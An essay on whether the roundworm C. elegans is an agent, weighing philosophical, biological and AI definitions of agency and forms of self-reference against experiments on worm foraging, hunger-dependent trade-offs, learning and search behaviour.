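# Is a Worm an Agent? Criteria for Agency in Organisms and Machines, and Whether Agency Requires Self-Reference

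## What is being asked when we ask whether a worm is an agent?

An agent is a system that does things rather than merely having things happen to it, as when someone dives into a river rather than slipping and falling in. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers all use the word, but they disagree about how little a system needs to qualify. For a system that can neither deliberate nor speak, this minimum is called minimal agency. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, is a good animal for testing proposals about it.

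Researchers disagree about whether this worm is an agent. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue that agency is immanent in living organisms, down to their basic life processes, and that there is no life without it. The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell also counts every organism as an agent. On such views, the worm qualifies because it is alive, and we don't need to observe its behavior first. According to emptywheel's blog post *Free will agency and evolution* (2023), the psychologist Michael Tomasello finds it hard to imagine that an animal with so few neurons has a goal, let alone pursues one flexibly. He calls the worm an "animate actor", and OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* places "Animate (Non-Agentive) Actors" at the lowest level of his hierarchy, below goal-directed agents.

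Both sides can agree on what the worm does. It lives in rotting organic matter and eats bacteria. It moves on when it finds none and moves away from noxious substances. They disagree about what else, if anything, would have to be true of the worm for it to count as an agent.

### Why this worm

*C. elegans* is mostly hermaphroditic, and biologists have identified all 302 of the hermaphrodite's neurons. The same cells are in nearly the same places in each individual. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them, which they had traced by hand through electron micrographs of thin slices. So if a philosopher proposes that agency needs some inner capacity, a biologist can at least look for the cells that would provide it, which nobody can yet do for a dog. The map shows which neurons touch which, but not what signals pass between them at a given moment.

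The worm's short list of behaviours helps too. An observer of a chimpanzee can always suspect that it has some ability nobody has tested. There is less room for that suspicion with a worm, so an argument about whether it acts or merely reacts sooner becomes an argument about what "acts" means.

"Worm" is a loose term for animals with a similar body shape. Earthworms are annelids, planarians are flatworms, and *C. elegans* is a nematode, more closely related to insects than to either. Darwin studied the behaviour of earthworms and speculated about their psychology, but his findings are not direct evidence about *C. elegans*, whose last common ancestor with the earthworm lived more than half a billion years ago.

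### Three uses of "agent"

Many philosophers take an agent to be someone who acts intentionally. A man who tips out his coffee because it has gone cold acts, since he meant to do it and could give a reason. If a stranger jogs his elbow and the coffee spills, he has not acted. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. A worm can't give reasons, so it fails this test almost by definition, and we learn very little about worms from that result.

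Biologists who call an organism an agent mean that it directs its own activity. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, a survey of the field, gives a typical definition from Sonia Sultan and colleagues, in which agency is a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities as conditions change. This definition does not require intention. Having effects is not enough to make something an agent, since, as Ball points out, the Sun warms the planets and a cyclone wrecks towns, but neither is an agent.

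A worm differs from a cyclone partly because its activity is subject to a norm, a standard by which a system's activity can succeed or fail for the system itself. A worm that cannot find bacteria starves, whereas a cyclone that weakens over land has not failed at anything. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) explains how the philosopher Samir Okasha uses norms to order the rival concepts of agency. His minimal concept covers any source of action whose motive force is internal, while his maximal concept requires that the activity express a prior mental intention. The concepts in between involve some normativity but no such intention. The minimal concept is broad enough to include a wind-up toy, which is driven by an internal spring, so it does little to settle whether a worm is an agent. That depends on how the intermediate concepts are defined.

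Some biologists reject all of this. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne call it theoretically unsound to hold that organisms have an agency which neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies that their criticism is broad, and agrees that anyone who did make such a claim would need strong proof. The two sides dispute few of the facts. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), even the most gene-centric biologists accept that many organisms adapt their behaviour to present circumstances and can often be considered to make choices.

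AI researchers use the word "agent" most loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, the parts that move or switch things. Russell and Norvig want a term for designing programs, and a broad definition does no harm for that purpose.

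A household thermostat shows how much these uses differ. Its sensor reads the room's temperature, a circuit compares the reading with the value on the dial, and a switch turns on the boiler if the room is too cold. Engineers call this feedback control, which means comparing a sensed value with a reference value and acting to reduce the difference. That makes the thermostat an agent in the textbook's sense. It is far from being one in the philosopher's sense, because it intends nothing and has no reasons. It also fails the biologist's test, since it regulates the room but does nothing for its own upkeep, and a person chose the value on the dial. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) extend that last point to machines in general in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, arguing that when a machine appears to express agency, the agency is that of the people who made it.

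A worm has sensors and muscles, so it is an agent in the AI textbook's sense, as is a thermostat. People who say a worm is obviously an agent may be using that sense, while those who say it obviously isn't may be using the philosopher's. The remaining dispute is about the biologist's sense, including whether it requires enough of an agent.

The question need not have a yes-or-no answer. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent by its profile across seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch and a single nerve cell show almost none of these capacities. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, yet it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robot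 vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, and they contrast both with a grain of sand drifting in a current, even where its path looks the same.

Such profiles describe animals better than a single threshold does, but they don't settle where the threshold for agency lies. Chai and Railton still count the larva as an agent, but not the sand grain. Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, sets the threshold higher by tying agency to informed decisions about how to pursue a goal. Someone who agrees with him can accept every one of Chai and Railton's profiles and still disagree with them about where the threshold is.

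### How quickly judgements split

An informal exchange on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, shows what happens when people judge cases without first fixing a use. Wyeth (2026), in *We are confused about agency*, had criticised the slogan of the title, which is common among researchers working on the mathematical foundations of agency. Wyeth compares agency to life, which takes many forms through many mechanisms, and puts about 65% on "confused" being the wrong description. In the comments, one participant claimed to have no problem pointing out agents in the world. Another replied with a list of twenty cases and asked for a verdict on each. Some of the answers:

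| Case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | A very weak agent, or not one |
| Rocket that steers with a Kalman filter | Yes |
| Membrane of an *E. coli* bacterium | Unlikely to be a useful way of looking at it |
| Nematode worm | Yes |
| Dog | Yes |
| Amazon, the company | Yes |
| The United Kingdom | Sometimes useful, sometimes not |
| Claude, the AI model behind Anthropic's chatbot | Yes |
| Evolution by natural selection | No |

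The participant gave these answers "for fun", and they are evidence only of one person's intuitions. The rocket and the thermostat are both feedback controllers, but only the rocket gets a clear yes. Perhaps the difference is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of quantities such as position from noisy measurements, but the participant does not say. The membrane fares worse because it performs several loosely connected functions that make sense only within the whole bacterium. This reason concerns where one system ends and another begins.

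The plain "yes" for the worm is the odd answer. The same participant describes agents as a cluster of things that share properties such as learning, and planning to steer toward narrow targets. It is far from obvious that a worm plans anything, so the participant seems to have decided that the worm is an agent before arriving at this criterion.

Another commenter bases agency on self-sufficiency, so that an agent must persist, maintain itself, set its own goals and act without coercion. Thermostats fail because they do not set their own goals. By this standard, a worm has a much better claim to agency than a chatbot, whereas the answers in the table treat the two alike. Changing the criteria therefore changes how systems rank as agents, as well as where the cutoff falls.

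### Agency, feeling and moral standing

Whether a worm is an agent is a separate question from whether it is sentient, meaning whether it has experiences that feel good or bad. A company pursues goals, but few people think it suffers. A patient whose anaesthetic fails while a paralysing drug still works can feel but is unable to act. Ball reports that biologists now rarely make agency depend on conscious intention, and he cites Aristotle's remark that purpose can be present even where nobody sees the agent deliberate. Showing that a worm is an agent would also not settle whether it has moral standing, that is, a claim to consideration for its own sake.

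### Four kinds of self-reference

The self comes into the argument partly through an objection from James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London. He told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used to describe human behaviour. In his view, biologists who extend it to all life risk imputing "a kind of cryptic self-awareness" to every organism. Definitions of biological agency do use words like "self-regulating" and "self-maintaining", but reflexive wording doesn't imply a self. We say that a river empties itself into the sea without inferring that it has one. It matters which relation to itself a system is supposed to have, and there are at least four candidates.

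1. *Self-production*: a system's processes make and repair the parts on which those same processes depend. A cut finger heals. A scratched car door stays scratched until somebody paints it.
2. *Self-world discrimination*: the system separates sensory change that its own movement causes from change that the world causes. When you glance across a room, the image sweeps over your retina and the room still seems to stand still. Press gently on the side of your eye and the room appears to jump.
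3. *Self-model*: a world model is an internal structure from which a system can predict the consequences of actions, and a self-model is the part of it that stands for the system itself and helps it choose what to do. A cyclist who looks at the gap between two cars and judges that the handlebars won't fit is using one.
4. *Self-directed thought*: a thought, intention or proof has content that refers to its own thinker or to itself. "I am the one who left the gate open" is such a thought. "Someone left the gate open" is not, even if the thinker is the culprit.

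"Agency requires self-reference" is therefore four claims, and each rules out different things. If agency requires self-production, every living cell meets the condition and a robot vacuum fails it. If it requires a self-model, the vacuum may qualify, provided it marks its own position on its map and steers by it, but an oak probably doesn't, even though it can heal its bark. A requirement of self-world discrimination matters most for things that move about, because their own movement keeps changing what they sense. If agency requires self-directed thought, human infants may not qualify, and worms are even less likely to.

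Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Suppose someone argues that a living thing maintains itself, that whatever maintains itself has a self, and that whatever has a self must be at least dimly aware of it. The argument starts with self-production and ends with self-directed thought, and only the word "self" connects the two. DiFrisco's objection would be correct against this argument, but it does not apply to a biologist who means only self-production.

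Published accounts of agency differ on this point, often implicitly. The definition from Sultan and colleagues requires something close to self-production but does not require thought. Chai and Railton include self-monitoring and representation of the system's own state among their seven capacities. They reserve self-reflection for more sophisticated agents and do not list self-repair.

"Requires" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nothing without self-reference counts as an agent, which is a claim about the concept of agency. It can also mean that nothing could steer itself toward food and away from harm without self-reference, which is a claim about how control works. A single counterexample would refute the second claim, and the worm might be one, depending on what it can do and which kinds of self-reference it lacks.

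## What do worms do, and how much of it is choice?

The simplest account of a worm's behavior is that it consists only of reflexes. In a reflex, a stimulus sets off a fixed response, as when a doctor taps you below the kneecap and your leg kicks whether or not you want it to. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has sensed to what it does, and a plain reflex is a policy whose only input is the present stimulus. Experimenters can test whether a worm has only reflexes by keeping the stimulus constant and changing something else, such as how long the worm has gone without food. If the worm then behaves differently, a plain reflex can't be the whole explanation.

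This would not mean that the worm has made a choice. In the ordinary sense, choosing means comparing what two courses of action would lead to and taking one because of the comparison. Many policies are more flexible than a knee-jerk reflex but don't involve choice in this sense. They vary with hunger, recent experience or chance, without predicting anything.

### Climbing a gradient

A worm a millimetre long usually reaches the source of an attractive odour, even though it can't see where the odour comes from. It crawls forward in runs, and every so often it backs up and sets off in a new direction. It turns more often when the concentration of the odour is falling and less often when it is rising. Biologists call this klinokinesis, a kind of biased random walk. Suppose a worm turns every 30 seconds on average while the smell gets stronger and every 10 seconds while it gets weaker. Each turn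 may point the worm anywhere, but it drifts toward the source because its runs in that direction last three times as long as its runs away.

Worms also steer gradually, which biologists call klinotaxis. The head swings from side to side as the worm crawls, and the worm bends its path toward the side where the smell is stronger. According to the review *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis of decision-making*, both methods are efficient where gradients are strong but work poorly where food is sparse and its smell is faint or patchy.

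The sensory neurons help by responding to changes. Larsch, Flavell and colleagues (2015), in *A Circuit for Gradient Climbing in C. elegans Chemotaxis*, found that the odour-sensing AWA neuron pair and the AIA neurons downstream of it respond best to small increases in odour. AWA also becomes less sensitive with exposure, by an amount that depends on the odour's concentration and what the worm smelled earlier. A worm can therefore detect a slight increase against a faint or strong background.

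A reflex explains nearly all of this if we count the change in concentration as the stimulus. The worm has to retain a trace of what it smelled a moment ago, but it doesn't have to represent where the source is, or that there is one. Bacteria, which have no neurons, climb gradients by the same kind of random walk. Reaching food by a different route each time is therefore weak evidence of choice, even though it looks purposeful.

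### One odour, several responses

The odour of isoamyl alcohol attracts worms. A pair of sensory neurons called AWC goes quiet when the odour arrives and becomes active when it disappears, and this activity makes the worm more likely to reverse. The neurons respond reliably across trials, but the worm reverses on only some of them.

In *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015) looked for where in the circuit the response stops being reliable. They held worms in a small chamber, delivered one-minute pulses of the odour to the nose, and recorded from three types of neuron between AWC and the muscles: AIB, RIM and AVA. AVA drives backward movement. The neurons carried a protein that glows more brightly as calcium rises, which roughly tracks their electrical activity. Even when nothing in the chamber changed,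 all three types switched between a high state (on) and a low state (off), staying in each for a few seconds to several minutes. Of the eight possible combinations, only three lasted longer than ten seconds: all on, all off, and AIB alone on.

The effect of the odour depended on the state of the network when it arrived. If only AIB was on, the odour always switched it off. If all three neurons were on, they usually switched off together within seconds, but sometimes they did not respond. When Gordus and colleagues blocked the chemical signals that RIM sends to other neurons, over 80% of the neurons they recorded switched off promptly. Freely moving worms with the same block also responded to the odour more reliably. Faint or noisy smells can't explain the original variability, because worms remain unpredictable at concentrations a thousand times above the weakest they can detect.

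These results rule out a plain reflex, because the worm does different things even when the same stimulus produces the same signal in its sensory neurons. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs drew a broader lesson from them in his blog post *watching a paradigm shift in neuroscience* (2015). He adds *C. elegans* to a growing list of animals whose nervous systems are active even without stimuli, so that stimuli modulate ongoing activity. Later imaging of many more neurons is consistent with this view. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports typically three or four switches in a twelve-minute recording, some with no stimulus present.

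But an unpredictable response isn't necessarily a chosen one, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. The neurons stayed on or off for exponentially distributed times, as we'd expect if the chance of switching in the next second were the same however long the state had already lasted. Gordus and colleagues leave open whether the underlying process is random, chaotic or merely complex. They also recorded mostly from restrained worms, in the presence of a drug that could have altered the network's activity. The experiment locates a source of variation inside the animal, but it doesn't show that the variation serves what the worm needs at that moment, which would require the response to depend on something like hunger.

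### A hungry worm and a dangerous barrier

Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architecture of Hunger-Dependent Multisensory Decision Making in C. elegans*, tested whether worms would cross a dangerous barrier to reach the smell of food. On an agar plate with no food, they drew a ring, 1 cm across, of concentrated fructose solution, which pulls water out of a worm's body and can kill it. They placed two drops of diacetyl, which smells like food to a worm, outside the ring. Then they put ten worms in the middle and counted how many had left the ring after fifteen minutes.

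With a moderately strong ring (2 molar), about 30% of the worms left when there was no food odour, and 80% left when there was. Mutants that lack the receptor for the odour, diacetyl, showed no such increase, so the increase depended on smelling it. A stronger ring (3 molar) held almost every well-fed worm, with or without the odour. Fifteen minutes without food beforehand didn't change this, but about half the worms crossed the stronger ring after an hour without food, and still more crossed after five hours.

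Ghosh and colleagues also worked out much of the mechanism. A pair of sensory neurons called ASH detects the sugar and makes the worm back away. ASH also excites RIM, the same neurons that made the odour response unpredictable. RIM then releases a chemical called tyramine, which makes ASH more sensitive to the sugar. This feedback strengthens the worm's avoidance, so a fed worm near the ring becomes less likely to cross it. Hunger makes RIM less active, so less tyramine reaches ASH, and ASH responds less strongly to the same ring.

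Several interventions support this account. Mutants that can't make tyramine, or whose ASH neurons can't detect it, crossed the stronger ring even when well fed. When the researchers silenced RIM directly, about half of the fed worms crossed, as if they had gone without food for an hour, and an actual hour without food didn't increase crossing further. Tyramine on the plate made worms that had missed an hour's food behave like fed ones. Five hours without food increased crossing even in mutants without a working loop, so some other pathway, still unidentified, must also contribute.

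A fixed rule of retreating from strong sugar can't explain why a worm crosses a ring that would have held it an hour earlier. A slightly richer rule can. Let $A$ be the pull of the odour, $S$ the strength of the sugar and $g$ the worm's sensitivity to sugar, and suppose that the worm goes forward whenever

$$A > g\,S.$$

If $A = 4$ and $S = 5$, a fed worm with $g = 1$ turns back, because 4 is less than 5. If hunger lowers $g$ to 0.7, the right-hand side falls to 3.5 and the worm crosses. This model is much simpler than the real circuit, but it reproduces the basic trade-off. Nothing in it represents starvation, death by drying out, or the food on the other side. Ghosh and colleagues' simulation is almost as simple, with two kinds of sensory neuron, RIM, and two motor neurons that bend the body. They fitted it only to the behaviour of fed worms, but inhibiting RIM in the simulation still reproduced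 the pattern of the hunger results.

So the worm weighs danger against food only in the sense that both affect whether it crosses, and hunger changes how much each counts. This is more than a reflex, and it serves the animal's needs, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the worm considers what will happen if it crosses.

Other experiments suggest that such trade-offs are common. According to *Serotonergic Signaling Governs Caenorhabditis elegans Sensory Response to Conflicting Chemosensory Stimuli*, worms deprived of food avoid a pheromone that normally drives them to disperse, but stop avoiding it when the experimenters mix it with an extract of food. The effect depends on the strength of the extract. Rengarajan, Yankura and colleagues (2019), in *Feeding state sculpts a circuit for sensory valence in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that a worm's response to carbon dioxide depends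 on whether it has fed. *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* reports that a gut infection can override the influence of hunger. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, report that effort is also a factor.

Inheritance also affects how worms weigh attractive odours against repellent ones, so part of what looks like an individual worm's boldness is inborn. The review *On collective behavior in C. elegans* describes an experiment that placed a stripe of repellent odour between worms and an attractive odour. Descendants of recently caught wild worms crossed the stripe, but the standard laboratory strain generally did not.

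### Taking or leaving a patch of food

In the ring experiment, the worm responds to present signals and to a record of when it last ate. *Accept–reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans* (Haley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the quality of earlier meals also matters. The researchers placed worms in a 30 mm arena with 19 small patches of bacteria and filmed them for an hour. The patches were about twenty times thinner than the food the worms had grown up on. The 50 worms in this first experiment each met a patch about 8 times on average.

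Early in the hour, most worms crossed a patch and left within two minutes. Later they tended to stay, often for tens of minutes. They slowed down sharply at the edges of patches from the start, so they hadn't overlooked the early ones. The researchers repeated the test at twelve densities of bacteria, with 443 worms in all. Worms settled at once when the density was close to what they were used to. They never settled on the thinnest patches, where they apparently didn't detect the bacteria. At densities in between, they passed over an average of 5 to 19 patches, depending on density, before settling on one no better than those they had left.

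Haley and colleagues modelled the probability $p$ that a worm accepts the patch it has just met. In simplified notation, their model is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_D D + w_T T + w_M M + w_E E.$$

Here $D$ is the density of the present patch, $T$ is the time since the worm last left a patch where it had fed, $M$ is the density of the patch it met just before this one, and $E$ is the density of the last patch where it fed. The constant $b$ is the worm's general readiness to accept a patch. Each $w$ is a weight that the researchers estimated from the behaviour, and a positive weight means that acceptance becomes more likely as its variable increases. The weights on present density and time without food were positive. The weights on the densities of the two earlier patches were negative, so a worm that has recently met or eaten rich food is less likely to accept thin food.

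The worms took much longer to settle for the first time than they would have if only the present density mattered, in which case the first encounter would have been the most likely one. Adding time without food to the model produced some delay, but too little, and including the earlier patches improved the predictions again. The researchers then tested the model on new worms in arenas with several densities, without adjusting the weights, and the version that included earlier patches did better. In a separate two-hour experiment, time since feeding predicted acceptance but time since the move did not, which helped rule out the possibility that the worms were just recovering from the stress of the move.

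Neither a plain reflex nor one adjusted only by hunger can explain this behavior, because the worm's past meals matter. Haley and colleagues suggest that the worm forms an expectation of how rich its surroundings are and updates it as it samples. They compare the rejection of thin patches to delayed gratification, while allowing that delayed gratification may require less complex cognition than people had supposed.

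A more modest reading is that rich food leaves a fading after-effect in the worm's nervous system that makes thin food count for less, much as a bag feels light after a heavy suitcase. The equation would show the same signs in that case, because it describes which past events matter and in which direction, and both an after-effect and an expectation can fit that description. One result favours the modest reading. In some arenas with only one patch, worms still left it repeatedly before settling there, although a worm that knew this was the only food would gain nothing by leaving.

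Even the word "reject" is an interpretation. A worm apparently has to touch a patch to assess it, so a short visit could be a rejection or an acceptance followed by an early departure. Haley and colleagues acknowledge that they could describe the same data entirely as decisions about when to leave. They prefer "reject" because visits fall into two distinct groups, short and long, and the short ones appear to be as brief as a visit can be. That choice is reasonable, but the evidence for memory doesn't depend on it.

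The memory may also record little. In *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*, Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023) argue that a worm mostly responds to the density of bacteria and disregards their strain.

### Searching when the food is gone

A worm moved from food to a bare plate turns often and stays near where it started. After about fifteen minutes, it turns much less and travels farther. The plate has no gradient for the worm to climb. *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans* (Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee, 2014) proposes that the worm moves as if to learn as much as possible about where food is.

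Their model starts with a high probability that food is nearby. At each step the searcher makes the move that it expects to be most informative. Smelling nothing is informative too, since it makes nearby food less likely. If $A$ is the hypothesis that there is food in the area and $n = 0$ means that the searcher has detected no odour, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{t+1}(A) = p_t(A)\,\frac{P(n=0 \mid A)}{P(n=0)}.$$

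For example, a searcher might start out 90% confident that food is near. If food is near, the searcher still has an 80% chance of smelling nothing in a given minute, and if there is no food, it certainly smells nothing. After one minute without a scent, the probability that food is near falls from 90% to about 88%. After ten such minutes it is about 49%, and after fifteen about 24%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a searcher could gradually lose confidence in a place without finding direct evidence against it. In the model, the searcher's path circles the starting area for a while and then abruptly heads outward.

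Individual worms also switched fairly abruptly, within a few minutes, although the average over many worms looks gradual. Calhoun and colleagues fitted the model to where worms ended their local search, and it then also matched how long those searches lasted. In their most telling test, worms taken from thin food turned just as much as worms taken from rich food. If the early turning were only a reaction to a sudden drop in odour, the worms from thin food should have turned less, because their drop was smaller.

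Calhoun and colleagues showed that a process far simpler than calculating probabilities gives nearly the same result. The fit therefore doesn't show that worms calculate probabilities, and the researchers don't claim that they must. In the simpler process, a quantity rises at a roughly steady rate, with some jitter, and the worm leaves when the quantity reaches a threshold. The researchers estimate that three neurons would be enough. The process works much like a timer, which natural selection could have set to suit the usual spacing of food.

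Later work strengthens the case for a simple mechanism. *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales in C. elegans* treats the search as a series of runs that end at random, with no estimate of where food is. The foraging review mentioned above also classes the worm's search as a biased random walk that an animal can produce by switching between behavioural states. But experience may adjust this process. *Neural Mechanisms for Evaluating Environmental Variability in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015) reports that worms register how variable their food is during a critical period and later search differently as a result. It identifies a pair of sensory neurons that responds to this variability and a downstream circuit that depends on dopamine.

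A timer that experience can adjust explains most of the search. A plain reflex can't explain it, because the worm changes its behaviour while its surroundings stay the same.

### Learning and its limits

Worms also learn to associate particular smells with their consequences. The smell of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* PA14 attracts inexperienced worms, but the bacterium infects their gut. After feeding on it for some hours, worms tend to avoid the smell. *NMDAR-mediated modulation of gap junction circuit regulates olfactory learning in C. elegans* reports that AIB, AVA and RIM, the three types of neuron that Gordus and colleagues studied, respond differently to odour after such learning.

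An attractive smell normally quiets the AVA neurons, so the worm reverses less and keeps going toward the source. After training with PA14, the same smell quiets them less. In *Locomotion modulates olfactory learning through proprioception in C. elegans*, experimenters silenced another pair of neurons, AVB, which promotes forward movement. The worms' initial preferences stayed the same, but they learned much less.

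This kind of learning rules out a fixed reflex but not an adjustable one. Illness changes how strongly an odour suppresses reversals, so the worm turns back more often the next time it meets the odour. The worm doesn't have to remember having been ill or expect to be ill again. To find evidence of expectation, an experimenter could teach worms that a movement leads to a certain food, make that food harmful in a separate setting, and then see whether they give up the movement before trying it again. Avoiding a smell that accompanied the illness is much weaker evidence. Haley and colleagues think worms' spatial memory is also likely to be limited, which would help explain why worms kept leaving the only patch in the arena.

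### Earthworms and paper triangles

In *The Formation of Vegetable Mould, through the Action of Worms* (1881), Charles Darwin looked for something closer to judgement in how earthworms pull leaves into their burrows to plug them at night. A leaf goes in most easily by its narrow end. Darwin pulled 227 withered leaves out of burrows and found that the worms had taken 80% by the tip, 9% by the base and 11% by the middle. Rhododendron leaves are often narrower near the stalk, and worms more often pulled these in by the base.

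Leaves were familiar to the worms, so Darwin also cut 303 long, narrow triangles out of writing paper, greased them against the damp and scattered them on the ground. The worms drew 62% into their burrows by the pointed end, 15% by the middle and 23% by the base. A triangle has two corners at its base and only one at its point, so worms that grabbed corners at random would have favoured the base. Darwin seldom found the creases and dirt that failed attempts should have left on the paper, which he took as evidence that the worms had not found the pointed end by trial and error. He concluded that earthworms get some notion of an object's shape by touching it and deserve to be called intelligent.

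Elise Hanel in 1904 and Otto Mangold in the 1920s weakened the evidence from leaves by tracing much of the worms' preference to chemical differences between the tip of a leaf and its stalk. If worms pull on the tip because it tastes better, they need no notion of shape. Taste is a less likely explanation for the paper triangles, because the paper was the same all over. But a worm that feels along an edge and pulls wherever two edges meet at a sharp angle would also get most triangles in point first. Darwin had good evidence that earthworms respond to shape, but much weaker evidence that they understand how an object's shape affects whether it will go into a burrow.

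### Biting for two reasons

*Pristionchus pacificus* is a toothed nematode that eats bacteria and other worms but spares its own young. It easily kills larvae of *C. elegans*, but adults usually survive the bite and escape. Kathleen Quach and Sreekanth Chalasani, in *Flexible reprogramming of Pristionchus pacificus motivation for attacking Caenorhabditis elegans* (2022), found that these bites still benefit *Pristionchus*, because a bitten adult keeps away from the bacteria and leaves more for *Pristionchus* to eat.

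A predator has more reason to bite as bacteria, its other food, run out, whereas an animal defending a patch of bacteria has no reason to bite if the patch is empty. Quach and Chalasani found that *Pristionchus* adjusted its biting by different rules in the two cases and also changed how it searched for *C. elegans*. A drug that blocks receptors for octopamine, a chemical signal related to tyramine, shifted both behaviors from the territorial pattern to the predatory one.

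A reflex to bite on contact can't produce this. Two separate reflexes, one for larvae and one for adults, would fit the biting better, but they wouldn't explain why one drug changes biting and searching together. An internal state seems to organise several activities around the same result. Of the experiments on worms, this one comes closest to showing that an animal does the same thing for different ends. But both patterns might have evolved, each tied to cues such as prey size and the amount of bacteria, in which case the worm would switch between two policies without comparing their outcomes.

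### Hunting with part of a brain

Flexible behaviour does not always depend on a few critical cells, though the circuits in *C. elegans*, with cells such as RIM, might suggest that it does. The three-banded panther worm, *Hofstenia miamia*, is a counterexample. It hunts small sea creatures and is an acoel, one of a group that probably branched off before the other animals with brains diverged. In an October 2025 preprint, *Distributed neural computation and the evolution of the first brains*, Chandra, Nejad and colleagues report that its brain has no distinct regions and is laid out differently from one worm to the next.

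Researchers offered *Hofstenia* worms two blocks of jelly, one of which contained rotifers, tiny animals the worms eat. Hungry worms went to the block with the rotifers and tried to attack, but full worms did not. The researchers then cut away parts of the brain. Severed tails, which had no brain, couldn't move. Worms without the right or the upper half of the head still found the food two days later, before the missing tissue had grown back. Removing the mouth made worms worse at finding the food, perhaps because this also removed important sensory cells.

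Losing brain tissue did impair worms on harder tasks. Worms missing about 80% of the brain could find food when rotifers were plentiful but not when they were scarce. In another test, worms had to chase a single live brine shrimp. Only one intact worm in twelve caught it, but intact worms followed its path 20 to 30 seconds behind. The more brain tissue a worm had lost, the worse it tracked the shrimp.

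Chandra and colleagues propose that the brain consists of many similar circuits, each able to do most of what the brain does. To test whether these circuits depend on one another, they cut worms' heads into sections that stayed attached to the body. Worms with two or four sections foraged normally. Those with six failed to find the food, although they could still move in a coordinated way and had lost no brain tissue. This suggests that the parts have to communicate, but the researchers tested the worms only an hour after cutting them, so injury may have contributed to the failure.

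In *Hofstenia*, what the whole animal does depends on its hunger and on what it senses, even when most of its brain is missing. The experiments therefore count against the argument that a simple animal isn't an agent if we can't find a part of its brain that does the choosing. They don't make the hunting more deliberate, since following a scent when hungry may require no more of *Hofstenia* than it does of *C. elegans*.

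## Is keeping oneself alive enough for agency?

The experiments give little evidence that a worm compares outcomes before it acts, but plenty of evidence that its behaviour helps to keep it alive. Some philosophers of biology think that keeping oneself alive matters more to agency than comparing outcomes. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) argue that an agent is a system that sustains itself partly by regulating its interactions with its surroundings. The system must be an individual, be a source of activity, and act according to norms of its own, but it does not need beliefs, intentions or a nervous system.

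### Individuals and norms

An observer can group almost anything into a "system". A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody works there. A robot's parts are physically joined, but people still decide what counts as part of it and what it is for. A living cell continually makes its own molecules, including the membrane around them, and so separates itself from its surroundings whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this individuality.

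They defend the condition with a regress argument. If an agent's boundary depended on an observer, that observer would also be an agent, whose boundary depended on another observer, and so on. It follows that some agents must define their own boundaries, but not that all must, because an observer that defines its own boundary could also draw one around a robot, ending the regress.

The normativity condition excludes movements like the hand tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease, which comes from the person's own body but which we don't call an action. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is because the tremor isn't directed at anything that could go well or badly for the person. If a cell doesn't take in enough sugar, the processes that make it up run down, so the cell's own organisation sets the norm, rather than a designer or an observer.

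### Causing one's own behaviour

The remaining condition, that an agent be a source of activity, seems to mean that an agent causes its own behaviour, though it is hard to say what that involves. Perhaps the agent must supply the energy, which would distinguish a swimming bacterium from a drifting one. But a gliding bird that steers to a chosen spot with slight movements of its wings is surely acting, even though it gets most of its motion from the wind.

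Even if agency requires changes inside the agent to precede and predict changes outside it, a statistician may struggle to find the agent from the order of events. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way, because gravity and air resistance dominate both falls. The two differ only for a split second at the edge, which the statistician would probably miss without a large sample of almost identical falls.

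Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker idea than causation. An agent *modulates* its coupling with the environment, which means that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other. They express this in three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of its environment. $Q$ stands for all the conditions that govern how they interact, and $p$ for the part of $Q$ that the system can change. The first two equations have the same form, since each side's rate of change depends on the states of both. In the third, the change in $p$ over a limited time $T$ depends on the system alone. The environment has no matching equation, so Barandiaran and colleagues call the condition interactional asymmetry.

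A diver stands on solid ground before jumping. A few muscle movements (changes in $S$) remove the ground's support (a change in $p$), and gravity then causes nearly all of the motion. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, because the rest of $Q$ is different there. Someone who slips also loses the ground's support, but not because their own body changed the conditions.

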